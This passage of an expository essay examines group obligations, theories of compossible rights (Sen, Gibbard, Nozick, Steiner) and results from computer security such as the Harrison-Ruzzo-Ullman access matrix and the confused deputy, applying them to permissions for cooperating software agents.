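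| **Angela uses the boat** | saved unharmed (10) | drowns (0) |
| **Angela swims** | drowns (0) | saved with injuries (6) |

Neither of Angela's options dominates the other, because using the boat is better if Bob uses it and swimming is better if he swims. The same is true for Bob, so all four joint actions consist of individually permissible actions. But for the pair as a group, using the boat together dominates the other three joint actions, which are therefore impermissible for the group.

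The inference from group to individual can fail too. If all that matters about the two servers is whether the site is up, staying online dominates going offline, so neither program may go offline. But the pair may have program 1 go offline while program 2 keeps running, since the site stays up. Tamminga and Hindriks prove the general point with a table of this form, taken from Horty. A designer who applied the dominance test to each program separately would cancel all maintenance. If the company also places some value on updates, going offline is better whenever the other server is running, and neither option dominates. Each program may then go offline, and if both do, the site goes down.

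Tamminga and Hindriks prove that a group and a smaller group inside it never have directly contradictory obligations, so a pair can't have a duty to bring about what one of its members has a duty to prevent. But contradictory obligations are possible when two groups overlap and neither contains the other. Suppose Angela and Bob could save the man by swimming, while Bob and Charlotte could save him with the boat, which only Charlotte can operate. Angela and Bob ought to swim, but Bob and Charlotte ought not to. The three of them together have neither obligation, because either rescue would save him.

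Tamminga, Duijf and Van De Putte prove in *Expressivity Results for Deontic Logics of Collective Agency* that no statement about individual obligations is equivalent to a statement of a group's obligation, even if it also mentions what groups can bring about. Much like the radio example, their proof compares two tables. In one, the outcome is good when two agents make matching choices, and in the other it is good when their choices differ. Every statement about individual obligations and group abilities has the same truth value for both tables, yet the agents ought to match in the first and ought not to in the second. They also cite a companion proof that background assumptions about individuals do not close a similar gap for group permissibility.

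Tamminga and Hindriks assume that a group is nothing more than its members, and anyone who has the whole table of joint outcomes can read off what the pair should do. The difficulty arises for an auditor who has separate records of each agent's duties and the results it can guarantee, but not the table.

### When everyone does their best

A similar problem arises in ethics for act utilitarianism, the view that an act is right if no alternative open to the agent would have better consequences. Suppose Angela and Bob both swim. Given that Bob is swimming, the man would drown if Angela took the boat, so she acts rightly on this view, and by the same reasoning so does Bob. Yet together they could have brought the man back unharmed.

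Regan built a book-length argument about utilitarianism around this problem in *Utilitarianism and co-operation*. In his example, two people called Whiff and Poof each have a button. The result is worth 10 if both push, 6 if neither does and 0 if only one does. The rescue table uses the same numbers. If Angela swims and Bob takes the boat, both actions are permissible under the dominance test but wrong under act utilitarianism, because each of them could have saved the man by switching. The only inferior outcome that act utilitarianism still permits is the one in which both choose the worse rescue.

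In *Doing Our Best*, Hayward (2023) traces the failure to how act utilitarianism treats other people. Angela takes Bob's choice as given. But Bob is also deciding what he ought to do, and his conclusion affects what she can achieve. A moral theory that both follow therefore helps to create the circumstances each responds to.

The philosopher Frank Jackson concluded in 1987 that a group can act wrongly even though no member does. But he defended the principle that if a group acts rightly, each member's part in it is right. Tamminga and Hindriks reject even this principle. In their version of the rescue, Angela and Bob could agree to swim and then both take the boat without telling each other. The man lives, so the pair has done what it ought to do, although both members have broken the agreement.

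Derek Parfit considered cases in which no single act seems to matter, like that of the thousand programs whose queries together bring down a database. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. On this view, a program's queries aren't excused just because they made no difference on their own. The argument is less helpful in the rescue case. Angela and Bob could have avoided leaving the man injured, which they did by both swimming, but once Bob was in the water, only Angela's swimming could keep the man alive.

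### Duties for the group and duties to cooperate

One reply is that the duty belongs to the pair, which ought to have used the boat and failed to, whether or not either member did anything wrong. This gives the right verdict on all four joint actions in the table. But Angela and Bob may be strangers, and neither can work out what to do from a duty that belongs only to the pair. Virginia Held argued in 1970 that even a random collection of people can be responsible for failing to decide how to act, which at least gives Angela and Bob a reason to talk to each other.

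Tamminga and Hindriks fill the gap with what they call member obligations. Once the members have adopted a plan and everybody knows it, each has an obligation to do her part. If the plan is for both to use the boat, each breaks a member obligation by swimming. These obligations differ from individual ones, because both options still pass the dominance test for Angela considered alone. Tamminga and Duijf's *Collective obligations, group plans and individual actions* studies when such plans succeed in coordinating the members.

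A plan that leaves the members some choice can fail even when everyone follows it. In the original version of the rescue, "both swim or both use the boat" lists only good joint actions, but Angela can follow it by swimming while Bob follows it by taking the boat, and the man drowns. Tamminga and Hindriks therefore require a plan to be closed, which means that every mixture of the members' parts must also belong to the plan. A closed plan is a product in the sense of the product condition. If it contains only joint actions that are best for the group, the group can fail only if at least one member departs from the plan. The reply thus recovers a link between group failure and individual failure, but, as with separate permissions, one of the two good rescues has to be given up.

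The plan also gives poor guidance once somebody abandons it. Suppose Angela and Bob agree to use the boat, and Bob then dives in. Angela's member obligation is still to use the boat, and if she meets it, the man drowns. Tamminga and Hindriks accept that an individual obligation can outweigh a member obligation. But by their dominance test Angela has no individual obligation to swim, so she needs a duty that depends on what Bob is doing.

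Regan responds by giving each individual a duty to cooperate. The essay *Co-operative Utilitarianism* quotes his rule, which has two steps. Each agent first identifies the others who are willing and able to cooperate in producing the best consequences. She then does her part in the best plan for that group, given how everyone outside it behaves. If Angela and Bob are both willing, both use the boat. If Bob is set on swimming, Angela finds that he won't cooperate and swims too, which still saves the man. The rule gives the best attainable result in both cases, while the agreed plan fails in the second.

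Regan's rule requires more than a choice of action, though. Two people who take the boat by luck, without considering whether the other is willing to cooperate, achieve the best result but have not followed the rule. A permission set contains only actions, so it cannot express the duty to consider the other person's willingness. The rule also does not choose between equally good plans. In the original rescue, two willing cooperators would still need some way to settle on swimming or the boat.

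The hardest step is to find out who is willing. If Angela and Bob cannot talk, each has to guess whether the other will take the boat. To get the best result on average, given the numbers in the table, Angela should take the boat only if she thinks there is more than a 37.5 per cent chance that Bob will take it. The same threshold applies to Bob. If each thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the other will take the boat, both will swim, and each will see the other do what they had thought most likely.

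## Theorems on rights that never conflict

Angela and Bob had to guess because the value of each one's choice depended on what the other did. A right can remove some of that dependence. For example, someone with a numbered cinema ticket doesn't have to predict where others will sit. If everyone's rights worked like this, the rights would be compossible, meaning that people could exercise all of them at the same time.

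Economists and philosophers have proved theorems about whether rights can avoid conflict, and the results depend on how they define a right. If a right is a power to settle part of the outcome, even very modest rights conflict. If a right is a freedom to choose from a set of permitted actions, rights need never conflict, but people who exercise them can still leave everyone worse off.

### Sen's liberal paradox

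The economist Amartya Sen treated rights as powers over the outcome. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), he proved that respecting such rights can go against a preference everyone shares. His best-known example involves two people, *i* and *j*, and a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. In option *x*, *i* reads the book; in option *y*, nobody does; and in option *z*, *j* does.

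Pattanaik and Xu (2006), in *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics*, suggest what the two might be thinking. Person *i* thinks the book is terrible and nobody should read it, but if somebody has to, he would rather it were him. Person *j* thinks it is excellent. She would most like *i* to read it, and thinks it would be a waste if nobody did.

| | *i*'s ranking | *j*'s ranking |
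|---|---|---|
| **Best** | *y*: nobody reads it | *x*: *i* reads it |
| **Middle** | *x*: *i* reads it | *z*: *j* reads it |
| **Worst** | *z*: *j* reads it | *y*: nobody reads it |

Options *x* and *y* differ only in whether *i* reads the book, which is his own business, so he has a right to decide between them. For the same reason, *j* has a right to decide between *y* and *z*. In Sen's framework, these rights make each person decisive over a pair, so society must rank that pair as that person does.

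Since *i* prefers *y* to *x*, society must rank *y* above *x*. Since *j* prefers *z* to *y*, society must rank *z* above *y*. Both prefer *x* to *z*, and the Pareto principle requires society to adopt any preference that everybody shares, so society must also rank *x* above *z*. The ranking is then a cycle, with *x* above *z*, *z* above *y* and *y* above *x*, so whichever option society picks, it ranks another one higher.

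Sen proved that this can always happen under three conditions. Society must produce a ranking with a best option for every possible combination of individual rankings, it must obey the Pareto principle, and at least two people must each be decisive over at least one pair of options. The rights in the third condition are tiny, but once one person is decisive over a single pair, the other two conditions prevent anyone else from being decisive over any pair.

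One solution is to limit which preferences count. Both people in the example are meddling, since each cares more about what the other reads than about their own reading. Dowding and van Hees (2003), in *The Construction of Rights*, object that "meddlesome" is a loaded word for something people often welcome. Most of us want our families to care how we are doing, even when they disagree about what would be good for us. A designer who writes all the agents could perhaps give them no preferences about one another's business, but no single designer can do this when different companies supply the agents.

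Sen preferred to give up the Pareto principle. Dowding and van Hees point out that this principle is itself a kind of right, one that makes the whole group decisive over every pair of options, so giving it up sacrifices the group's right in order to keep the individuals' rights.

Allan Gibbard proposed a third escape. Karni's *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics* describes it as making rights alienable, so that their holders can give them up. In the book example, *i* has a reason to do so. If both people insist on their rights, the Pareto principle must be violated and *j* gets the book, which is *i*'s worst outcome. If *i* gives up his right, society no longer has to rank *y* above *x* and can choose *x*, where he reads the book. Person *j* has no such reason, because if she gave up her right, the book would go unread, which is her worst outcome.

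### Gibbard's cycle without unanimity

Giving up the Pareto principle removes the conflict only because Sen's rights are so narrow. If a person may decide whether to read one book, she should presumably be able to do so whatever others are reading. Gibbard therefore made each person decisive over every pair of options that differ only in a matter personal to her. He proved in 1974 that these broader rights can conflict with one another even if society ignores unanimous preferences.

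An example with two people shows this. Each owns a white shirt and a blue one and has the right to choose which to wear. Person 1 always wants their shirts to match, and person 2 always wants the colors to differ. The table lists the four pairs of outcomes that differ in only one person's shirt.

| What stays the same | Who decides | Society must rank | Above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 wears white | Person 1 | both in white | 1 in blue, 2 in white |
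| 1 wears blue | Person 2 | 1 in blue, 2 in white | both in blue |
| 2 wears blue | Person 1 | both in blue | 1 in white, 2 in blue |
| 1 wears white | Person 2 | 1 in white, 2 in blue | both in white |

The rankings in the table, read from top to bottom, form a cycle from "both in white" through the other three outcomes and back again. Every outcome ranks below another one, so society again has no best option, even without the Pareto principle.

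In practice, the two people would each choose a shirt. One of them would be annoyed at the result, but it is hard to see how either had been denied the right to choose. Gibbard came to a similar view, and wrote in 1982 that the liberal paradoxes have "an air of sophistry" and must somehow create problems that do not really exist.

### A right without a guaranteed result

Dowding and van Hees trace the problem to Sen's definition, which makes every right a power to fix part of the social ranking. People often have rights without any such power. For example, everybody may have the right to buy a ticket to a concert that has fewer seats than fans. Fans who miss out still have that right, even though they can no longer get a ticket. But if each fan were decisive over whether they had a ticket, their rights would contradict each other as soon as the concert sold out.

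The definition also doesn't distinguish having a right from exercising it. Under Sen's account, if a person is decisive over two options, her preference alone fixes society's ranking of the pair. In ordinary life, someone can have a right to read a book and never open it. Sen replied that preferences can stand for the choices people would make if they faced just those two options. Dowding and van Hees answer that people exercise and violate rights through the choices they actually make.

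In 1992, Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura gave a sharper counterexample, also about shirts, which Pattanaik and Xu retell. The two people have the following rankings, and neither knows anything about the other's.

| | Person 1 | Person 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Best** | both in white | 1 in white, 2 in blue |
| **Second** | both in blue | 1 in blue, 2 in white |
| **Third** | 1 in white, 2 in blue | both in white |
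| **Worst** | 1 in blue, 2 in white | both in blue |

Suppose both are cautious, and each picks the shirt whose worst outcome is less bad. Person 1 wears white, because white leads at worst to her third choice and blue at worst to her last. Person 2 wears white by the same reasoning. But he would rather have worn blue, given that person 1 wore white. If he is decisive over that pair of outcomes, then by Sen's definition society has violated his right, even though he chose his shirt freely and nobody interfered.

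If both had instead been bold and picked the shirt that could lead to the best result, person 1 would have worn white and person 2 blue. The outcome would have been different, even though they had the same preferences and the same shirts to choose from. A rule that calculates the outcome from preferences alone can't allow for this difference, although one would expect it when people make their own decisions.

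### Rights as game forms

Robert Nozick had already suggested an alternative in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). On his view, people exercise their rights as they choose, which fixes some features of the world, and society then chooses among the remaining possibilities. The rights themselves do not rank outcomes. Peter Gärdenfors and Robert Sugden, and later Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura, developed formal accounts of rights along these lines.

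They use the game form, which lists the people involved, each person's available strategies, and the outcome of every combination of strategies. It leaves out preferences; adding them would turn it into a game. They represent rights by marking some strategies as permitted and the rest as forbidden. A person's rights then consist of her freedom to choose any permitted strategy and other people's duties to avoid forbidden ones. In the shirt example, each person may wear white or blue, and nobody may tear off another person's shirt. All four combinations of shirts can occur, so the cycle does not arise.

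Gärdenfors described rights in terms of what a person can guarantee. By wearing white, person 1 guarantees one of the two outcomes in which she wears white, and person 2's choice determines which one. In Dowding and van Hees's terms, a person is α-effective for a set of outcomes if she has a strategy that guarantees an outcome in the set, whatever permitted strategies the others adopt.

Rights of this kind never conflict as long as the strategies that secure them are permitted. Suppose that one person can secure an outcome in set *A*, another can secure an outcome in set *B*, and each adopts the strategy that does so. The first person's strategy guarantees that the outcome lies in *A*, and the second person's guarantees that it lies in *B*. So *A* and *B* share at least one outcome, and both people get what they had a right to. The same argument works for any number of people.

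The argument fails for a weaker notion, β-effectivity. A person is β-effective for a set of outcomes if the others, acting together, cannot guarantee an outcome outside it. Person 1 is β-effective for the outcomes in which the shirts match, because person 2 has no shirt that guarantees a mismatch. But person 2 is β-effective for the outcomes in which the shirts differ, because person 1 has no shirt that guarantees a match. If these were rights, both people could not enjoy them at once. So to avoid conflict, a right must cover only what its holder can secure without help.

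A game form also avoids conflicts between rights partly by leaving people to compete over outcomes that their rights don't guarantee. It has to specify an outcome for every combination of strategies, including the one in which two people head for the last seat in a cinema. If the faster one gets the seat, both have exercised a right to walk towards it, but their rights don't conflict because neither had a right to sit in it.

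Some rights are hard to treat this way because they depend on motives. Pattanaik and Xu give the example of a right to practise the religion of one's choice. An employer may dismiss a worker for many reasons, but not because she is a Muslim. If the game form permits dismissing her, it fails to protect her religion, but if it forbids dismissing her, she can never lose her job. Dowding and van Hees make a similar point about voting. Heavy traffic that makes someone too late to vote does not violate her right to vote, but an official who refuses to recognise her valid registration does. She is unable to vote in both cases, and the difference is what the official was trying to do.

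Pattanaik and Xu note that advocates of game forms seem to assume that nobody's rights have been violated unless somebody used a forbidden strategy. An auditor who searches software agents' access logs for forbidden actions makes the same assumption. The log would look the same whether an agent delayed a neighbour's job by accident or did it to get ahead in the queue.

### No conflict, yet everyone is worse off

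Sen's example becomes a game form if each person has a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Person *i* may read his copy or leave it unread, *j* may do the same with hers, and neither can interfere with the other's choice. Suppose that *i* still likes it best if nobody reads the book and now likes it least if both do, while *j* likes it best if both read it and least if nobody does. They rank the four outcomes as follows.

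| | *j* reads | *j* does not read |
|---|---|---|
| ***i* reads** | *i*'s worst, *j*'s best | second best for both |
| ***i* does not read** | third best for both | *i*'s best, *j*'s worst |

Whatever *j* does, *i* prefers not to read, and whatever *i* does, *j* prefers to read. So *j* reads and *i* does not, an outcome both rank third. Both would have preferred that *i* read and *j* did not. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each player has an option that is better for her whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if they both choose that option than if neither does.

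The game form removes the contradiction in Sen's paradox but not the bad result. Dowding and van Hees note that its inventors did not design it to prevent that result. They wanted a better description of what a right is, and they got one. But with these preferences, unless *i* and *j* can make a bargain, respecting their rights still means accepting an outcome that they unanimously reject.

The same structure can cause harm that anybody would recognise, though few people would say that *j* harms *i* by reading a novel. Suppose two programs query the same database, and each is allowed to send every query twice and use whichever answer arrives first. The times below are invented.

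| | Program 2 sends once | Program 2 sends twice |
|---|---|---|
| **Program 1 sends once** | both wait 4 seconds | 1 waits 7 seconds, 2 waits 3 |
| **Program 1 sends twice** | 1 waits 3 seconds, 2 waits 7 | both wait 6 seconds |

Each program saves a second by sending twice, whatever the other does, so if both minimise their own waiting time, both wait six seconds instead of four. Neither has blocked any of the other's actions, and both have fully exercised their permissions. Either program can lengthen the other's wait by sending twice, but both are worse off only if both do so.

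A designer can therefore infer very little about harm from the absence of conflict. Permissions don't conflict if the agents can carry out every combination of permitted actions, but they can still fail the product condition. A system can even be more dangerous because its permissions don't conflict. If only one maintenance program at a time could physically reach the controls, the programs' permissions to take a server offline would conflict at noon, and the site would stay up.

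### Steiner's argument for titles

Hillel Steiner sought rights that never conflict without weakening them into rights to try. In *An Essay on Rights* (1994), he argued that the only purpose of rights is to settle disputes, and that a set of rights that implies contradictory verdicts cannot serve that purpose. The review *Comments on Hillel Steiner's Essay on Rights* (1996) compares this with right of way. Drivers at a junction don't need to agree on whose journey matters more, as long as the rules always make clear who goes first.

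Rights to actions described in general terms can conflict. If everyone has a right to speak freely in public, two people may want to speak from the same spot at the same time, and only one can stand there. Steiner therefore described each action by its physical components, which are the objects it uses, its place and its time. He defined two actions as incompossible if their descriptions partly coincide, so that both need the same object or place at the same time. They are also incompossible if one coincides with a preliminary step that the other requires.

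The review retells an example of how conflicts arise when rights lack such descriptions. A florist has promised to deliver flowers to a wedding and to return his rented van. If the van is due back before the wedding, he can't do both, so the customer's right to the flowers conflicts with the rental agency's right to the van. The florist's freedom to use the van was what Steiner, following Jeremy Bentham, called a naked liberty, because nobody had a duty to let him keep the van. A vested liberty is completely protected by other people's duties. A duty that relies on a naked liberty may be impossible to fulfil.

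Steiner concluded that a set of rights is compossible if and only if the actions they cover do not overlap. A right that meets this standard is a property title, or something very like one, giving control over a particular thing for a particular period. If the florist's title to the van runs until six o'clock and the agency's begins at six, no instant belongs to both. People's rights then divide up the world with no gaps or overlaps. According to the review, this result is so strong that people with such rights could not exercise them in ways that obstruct each other even if they tried.

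He is right that non-overlap is sufficient, because two actions with no object, place or preliminary step in common can't physically prevent each other. But it isn't necessary, because people can often perform overlapping actions together. Two people can push the same car out of the snow. Two programs can read the same file at the same moment, although they can't both write different values to the same line of it. A designer who gave each program exclusive use of every file it touched would prevent conflicts, but also a lot of harmless sharing.

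Non-overlap is also the wrong test for harm, because each of the two maintenance programs could have an undisputed right to control its own server, and together they could still take the site down.

A defender of Steiner could reply that the visitors have rights too. If a visitor has a claim that the site be up at noon, the whole set of rights is no longer compossible, because the programs can use their titles in a way that defeats that claim, and someone has to limit the titles. On this view, harm is a conflict with a right that the designer forgot to list. The reply is fair, but it means that compossibility protects only the listed rights, and the designer must still work out which program's titles to limit.

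### A plot inside a ring

Even property titles can contradict one another if they are absolute. *Must Right-Libertarians Embrace Easements by Necessity?* (Dominiak, 2019) examines a puzzle about land that the libertarian economist Walter Block described using a bagel. One person, B, is the first to cultivate a ring of land and so, by the libertarian principle of first use, becomes its absolute owner. Nobody owns the land inside the ring. Another person, C, wants to cultivate it but can reach it only by crossing B's ring.

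If B may keep everyone off the ring, he also decides who can use the plot in the middle. This gives him control over land that he has never worked and that, by assumption, nobody has acquired any right to. Dominiak concludes that B's title can't be absolute and must be subject to an easement by necessity, a right for others to cross one piece of land when they have no other way to reach another.

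This does count as a conflict under Steiner's definition, because farming the plot requires first crossing the ring, which B controls. The puzzle is a problem for anyone who expects a simple rule such as "first user owns it outright" to produce titles that never conflict. Similarly, a computer program with exclusive control of the only connection to a database controls the database too, even if its permissions don't cover it.

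### How many rights survive

Dowding and van Hees think that Steiner's standard leaves people with almost no rights. They start from his claim that only one person at a time can possess the freedom to perform a particular action. On his account, they say, nobody has the freedom to post a letter in a certain mailbox exactly two minutes from now if many other people could get there first, even if none of them wants to. Other people could prevent almost anything more than a few seconds away, and some of them could start a nuclear war within the hour. People are therefore free to do only what they actually do, along with a few acts in the very near future that nobody could stop.

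The 1996 review makes a related objection using Steiner's example of the 1990 Wimbledon championship. Steiner held that Boris Becker and John McEnroe were both free to compete but could not both be free to win. The reviewer asks whether both would be free to concede a match. It seems that each would be, as long as the other did not in fact concede, although they could not both concede. People usually consider themselves free to take a bus seat if nobody else is going to take it, without first checking that nobody else could.

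Steiner can answer part of this by appealing to duties. Other people may be able to stop me from posting a letter, but if they all have a duty not to, my liberty is vested and their ability doesn't matter. Dowding and van Hees accept the distinction and ask what a world of fully vested liberties would look like. Other people also have a right to post letters, so my right could apply only between, say, 3:00 and 3:05 in the morning, when everybody else had a duty to stay away from the mailbox. Rights to demonstrate or to go to a concert would need similar slots. If a church is too small for everyone to attend on Sunday, some people would have no right to practise their religion there. So the set of compossible rights is either empty or too small to resemble what people mean by their rights.

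This objection to Steiner's standard is convincing as applied to human rights, but it has less force for software. Engineers routinely give one program exclusive use of a file or a device for a few milliseconds, then give the next program its turn. Programs have no sense of unfairness about when their turn comes. The main drawback is waiting time, along with the risk that a program fails while holding a resource the others need.

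Philosophers who want to keep ordinary rights have suggested other ways of handling conflicts. The 1996 review recommends repairing conflicts as they occur, much as judges refine the law from case to case. It argues that nobody can look up a complete physical description of everyone's rights in advance, because such descriptions come from settling disputes. Only actual conflicts show which gaps are worth closing. Waiting for a conflict is sensible when the first one leaves somebody without a taxi, but it is a poor policy when the first one destroys the only copy of a company's records.

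In *Compossible Rights Must Restrict Speech*, Wong instead builds the limits into the right from the start. If everybody has the same right to speak without interference, that right can't cover speech that stops others from exercising it, such as inciting a mob to silence them. Otherwise the right would both permit and forbid the same act. Wong accepts that this settles only clashes between two people's claims to the same right, not clashes between different rights, such as free speech and privacy.

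Dowding and van Hees propose replacing guarantees with probabilities. They measure how free a person is to do something by the chances that others will not prevent her from doing it on particular occasions. Suppose a protester has a 90 per cent chance of being left alone in one square, 60 per cent in another and 30 per cent in a third. Her freedom to protest is 0.9 if only the best opportunity counts, and 0.6 if the average counts. In practice, she has the right if the figure exceeds a threshold that depends on how important the right is and how much it costs to secure. With a threshold of 0.8, she has the right if the best opportunity counts but not if the average does, and Dowding and van Hees leave that choice open. Their approach allows rights to survive occasional conflicts. But it measures only whether people can act, so two maintenance programs that always succeed in taking their servers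 offline would get a perfect score, even if doing so together caused harm.

### Four demands that cannot all hold

Braham and van Hees (2014), in *The Impossibility of Pure Libertarianism*, prove that rights cannot satisfy completeness, conclusiveness, non-imposition and symmetry all at once. The example below, about the last seat in a cinema, illustrates how such conditions can conflict. It uses the everyday meanings of the four words, not the paper's definitions or proof.

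A system of rights is complete if the rights settle every case, and conclusive if nothing outside the rights may overrule them. It satisfies non-imposition if the outcome depends on what people choose, and symmetry if people in the same position have the same rights. Suppose two strangers arrive together and find one empty seat. If only one of them may take it, the rights violate symmetry. If neither may, the seat stays empty whatever they want, which violates non-imposition. If both may, the rights don't settle who sits down when both want to, so they are incomplete. An usher could toss a coin and turn one of them away, but that would overrule that person's right to take the seat, so the rights would not be conclusive.

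Kogelmann and Stich (2015), in *The Irrelevance of the Impossibility of Pure Libertarianism*, do not dispute the theorem but argue that it does not threaten libertarians, because some of the most prominent ones reject completeness and conclusiveness, and libertarianism requires neither condition. They also think that libertarians have strong reasons to reject both. If they are right, the theorem still rules out one ambitious kind of theory, but few libertarians need to defend it.

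Designers of permissions for software agents face a similar choice, though the drawbacks of each option differ. In the simplified version, giving up any one of the four demands removes the conflict over the seat. Designers have the same options when two programs need exclusive use of a device, such as the only backup drive.

| Demand given up | What the designer does | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | leaves it open who gets the drive if both ask at once | the programs may deadlock or damage each other's backups when this happens |
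| Conclusiveness | lets a supervisor refuse a permitted request | no program can rely on its permission, and backups stop if the supervisor fails |
| Non-imposition | forbids both programs to use the drive | nobody makes any backups |
| Symmetry | gives one program the even nights and the other the odd nights | a night goes to waste if its owner has nothing to back up |

Symmetry is usually the easiest property to give up. A program isn't wronged when another program gets the better slot, and alternating the nights evens out most of the difference. Giving up symmetry is harder to justify when the agents work for different people, since a customer whose agent always gets the worse slot has reason to complain. It is also harder to justify when nobody can predict who will need the drive. In that case, a supervisor that allocates the drive on request may be worth the loss of conclusiveness.

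## Proofs from computer security about combining permitted actions

A supervisor that allocates a backup drive on request changes the programs' permissions while the system is running. Permissions in an operating system also change constantly as users create and share files, and each of these steps is itself permitted. The product condition doesn't cover such changes because it assumes each agent's permission set is fixed. Since the 1970s, computer scientists have studied what a group of users can eventually do or find out when each of them takes only permitted steps.

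### The access matrix

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) describes a system's permissions with an access matrix. The matrix has a row for each subject, which is a user or a running program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. The paper's example has two subjects, Sam and Joe, and the table below adds a third, Mia.

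| | Code | Data |
|---|---|---|
| **Sam** | own | own |
| **Joe** | execute | read |
| **Mia** | no rights | no rights |

(The full matrix also has a column for each subject, because one program can have rights over another.)

The matrix describes a single moment, and a list of commands determines how it can change. Each command checks that certain rights are present in certain cells, then adds or deletes rights or creates or destroys subjects and objects. In Sam and Joe's system, anyone may create a file and become its owner. An owner may give any subject the right to read, write or execute the file, and may later take that right away. Under these commands, Mia can read Data only if Sam lets her.

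Suppose the system gains one more command, which lets anyone who can read a file give someone else the right to read it. If Sam shares the file with Joe, Joe can now share it with Mia. Both actions are permitted, but Sam may never have wanted Mia to see the file. Before sharing it, he would like to know who could end up with the right to read it.

Harrison and colleagues call a matrix safe for a right if no sequence of commands can ever put that right in a cell that lacked it. An owner can also ask whether a single file is safe. By this definition nearly every file is unsafe, because its owner can share it with anybody, as Sam can with Data. They therefore suggest removing trusted subjects from the matrix before asking. Data is still unsafe if Sam removes only himself, because Joe can pass on the right to read it, but it is safe if Sam trusts Joe and removes him too. So the answer depends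 on whom the owner trusts, which the matrix does not record.

### Why no algorithm can check every system

Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide, for every matrix and every list of commands, whether the matrix is safe. They proved this by showing that an access matrix can imitate a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one square at a time. Computer scientists already knew that no algorithm can tell, for every such machine, whether it will ever reach a chosen final state.

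The imitation uses one subject for each square of tape that the machine has visited. Each subject owns the next one, which keeps the squares in order. A subject's rights over itself record the symbol on its square, and the subject for the square that the machine is reading has an extra right that records the machine's current state. Each move of the machine becomes a command that checks for the rights that record the required state and symbol, deletes them and enters the new ones. If the machine moves past the last square, the command also creates a new subject.

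The machine's final state is one of these rights, and it appears in the matrix only if the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that could decide safety for every system could therefore decide whether any given Turing machine reaches its final state, which no algorithm can do. Every command in the proof checks for the rights it needs before changing anything, so stricter enforcement would not change the result.

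The theorem still allows proofs that particular systems are safe. Harrison and colleagues compare this to programming languages. No algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, but people have proved that the grammars of particular languages are not. They also show that for at least one fixed list of commands, no algorithm can correctly decide safety for every starting matrix, so knowing all of a system's rules is sometimes not enough to determine whether it is safe.

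Some restrictions on the commands make safety decidable. If each command makes only one change to the matrix, any possible leak can happen within a limited number of steps, so an algorithm can try every sequence up to that limit. For a system with four kinds of right and a matrix the size of Sam's, Harrison and colleagues' formula gives a limit of 97 commands before the one that leaks the right. But such a system can't create a file and give it an owner in one command, which even their simplified version of the Unix operating system needs to do. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found an error in the 1976 proof of how hard this restricted problem is and corrected it.

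Safety is also decidable if no command can create subjects or objects, because the matrix then has a finite number of possible states. Even with only three subjects, two files and four kinds of right, the full matrix has 15 cells and 2⁶⁰ possible states, more than a billion billion. Harrison and colleagues proved that this version of the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Real computers can hold only a limited number of files, so safety is decidable for them too, but deciding it may take too long to be useful.

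Safety remains undecidable even if commands cannot delete anything and rights can only accumulate, according to *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*, a set of lecture slides from Purdue University. But carefully chosen rules can make safety easy to decide. *Foundational Results*, a chapter of the textbook *Computer Security: Art and Science*, describes a system that Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented in 1976, in which the time needed to decide safety grows only in proportion to the size of the system. A designer who wants to be able to verify safety should therefore start from sharing rules that an algorithm can check, because rules written without that in mind may be impossible to check.

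A matrix that is safe in this sense can still allow harm, because the definition covers who can gain a right, not the effects of using existing rights. The two maintenance programs start with the right to take their own servers offline and never gain another, so their matrix is safe, but the site still goes down at noon.

### The confused deputy

An access matrix can also be misleading when one subject acts on behalf of another. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells what he calls a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could use a compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form the machine can run, and could name a file for its debugging information. The compiler also collected statistics for Tymshare in a file in the compiler's directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to that directory, which also held the billing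 records. One customer named the billing file as the place for the debugging information, and the compiler overwrote it.

The customer had no right to change the billing file, so anyone who looked at his row in the matrix would have thought the file was safe from him. But the compiler did have that right and used it on his behalf. The compiler did only what it always did, so the customer's request was enough to destroy the records, and this is not quite joint harm. Still, an agent's own permissions don't limit what it can cause if other agents will act on its requests.

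Hardy considers several repairs. The compiler could refuse to write debugging information in its own directory, but some people had legitimate reasons to put it there. It could refuse to overwrite the billing file, but then someone would have to update the compiler whenever the directory gained another sensitive file. Tymshare did let the compiler choose between its own authority and the customer's each time it opened a file, but other programs soon needed more than two authorities. The rule for opening a file eventually contained fourteen "ands" and "ors". Each new exception created security holes in previously secure programs, and each new restriction broke legitimate programs.

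Hardy preferred capabilities, which are tokens that each identify a file and authorise whoever holds them to use it. The compiler has its own capability for the statistics file, and the customer supplies one for the debugging file. A customer who has no capability for the billing file can't supply one, so the compiler never writes there for him. Whether a write is allowed then depends on the requester's authority as well as the compiler's. Capabilities don't solve the problem with the two servers, because each maintenance program would be using a valid capability for its own server.

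### Separation of duty

In 1987, David Clark and David Wilson drew attention to security rules that businesses use to keep their records accurate rather than secret. One such rule, separation of duty, requires different people to carry out different steps of a transaction. For example, one clerk may enter a payment and another may approve it, but nobody may do both for the same payment.

A company can enforce this with a fixed matrix by letting some clerks only enter payments and others only approve them. Ten clerks can form 90 safe pairs in which one enters a payment and a different one approves it, but a fixed division allows at most 25 of them, with five clerks in each role. The company loses the rest because the permitted pairs form a product, as with the factories on the river. If the system instead checks who entered each payment before it accepts an approval, all 90 pairs are available.

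Nash and Poland give an example of a separation-of-duty policy that changes with events in this way. They found that the mechanisms required by the US Defense Department's computer security criteria cannot implement it on their own, although real businesses use it and it is efficient to implement. A policy like this adds a rule that covers several parties, because whether one clerk may approve a payment depends on what another has done.

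Separation of duty means that a fraud one clerk could otherwise commit alone takes two clerks, so the safeguard fails if they collude. It also fails if the second clerk approves requests without checking them, which is easy to do when each clerk assumes the other is being careful.

### The Chinese wall

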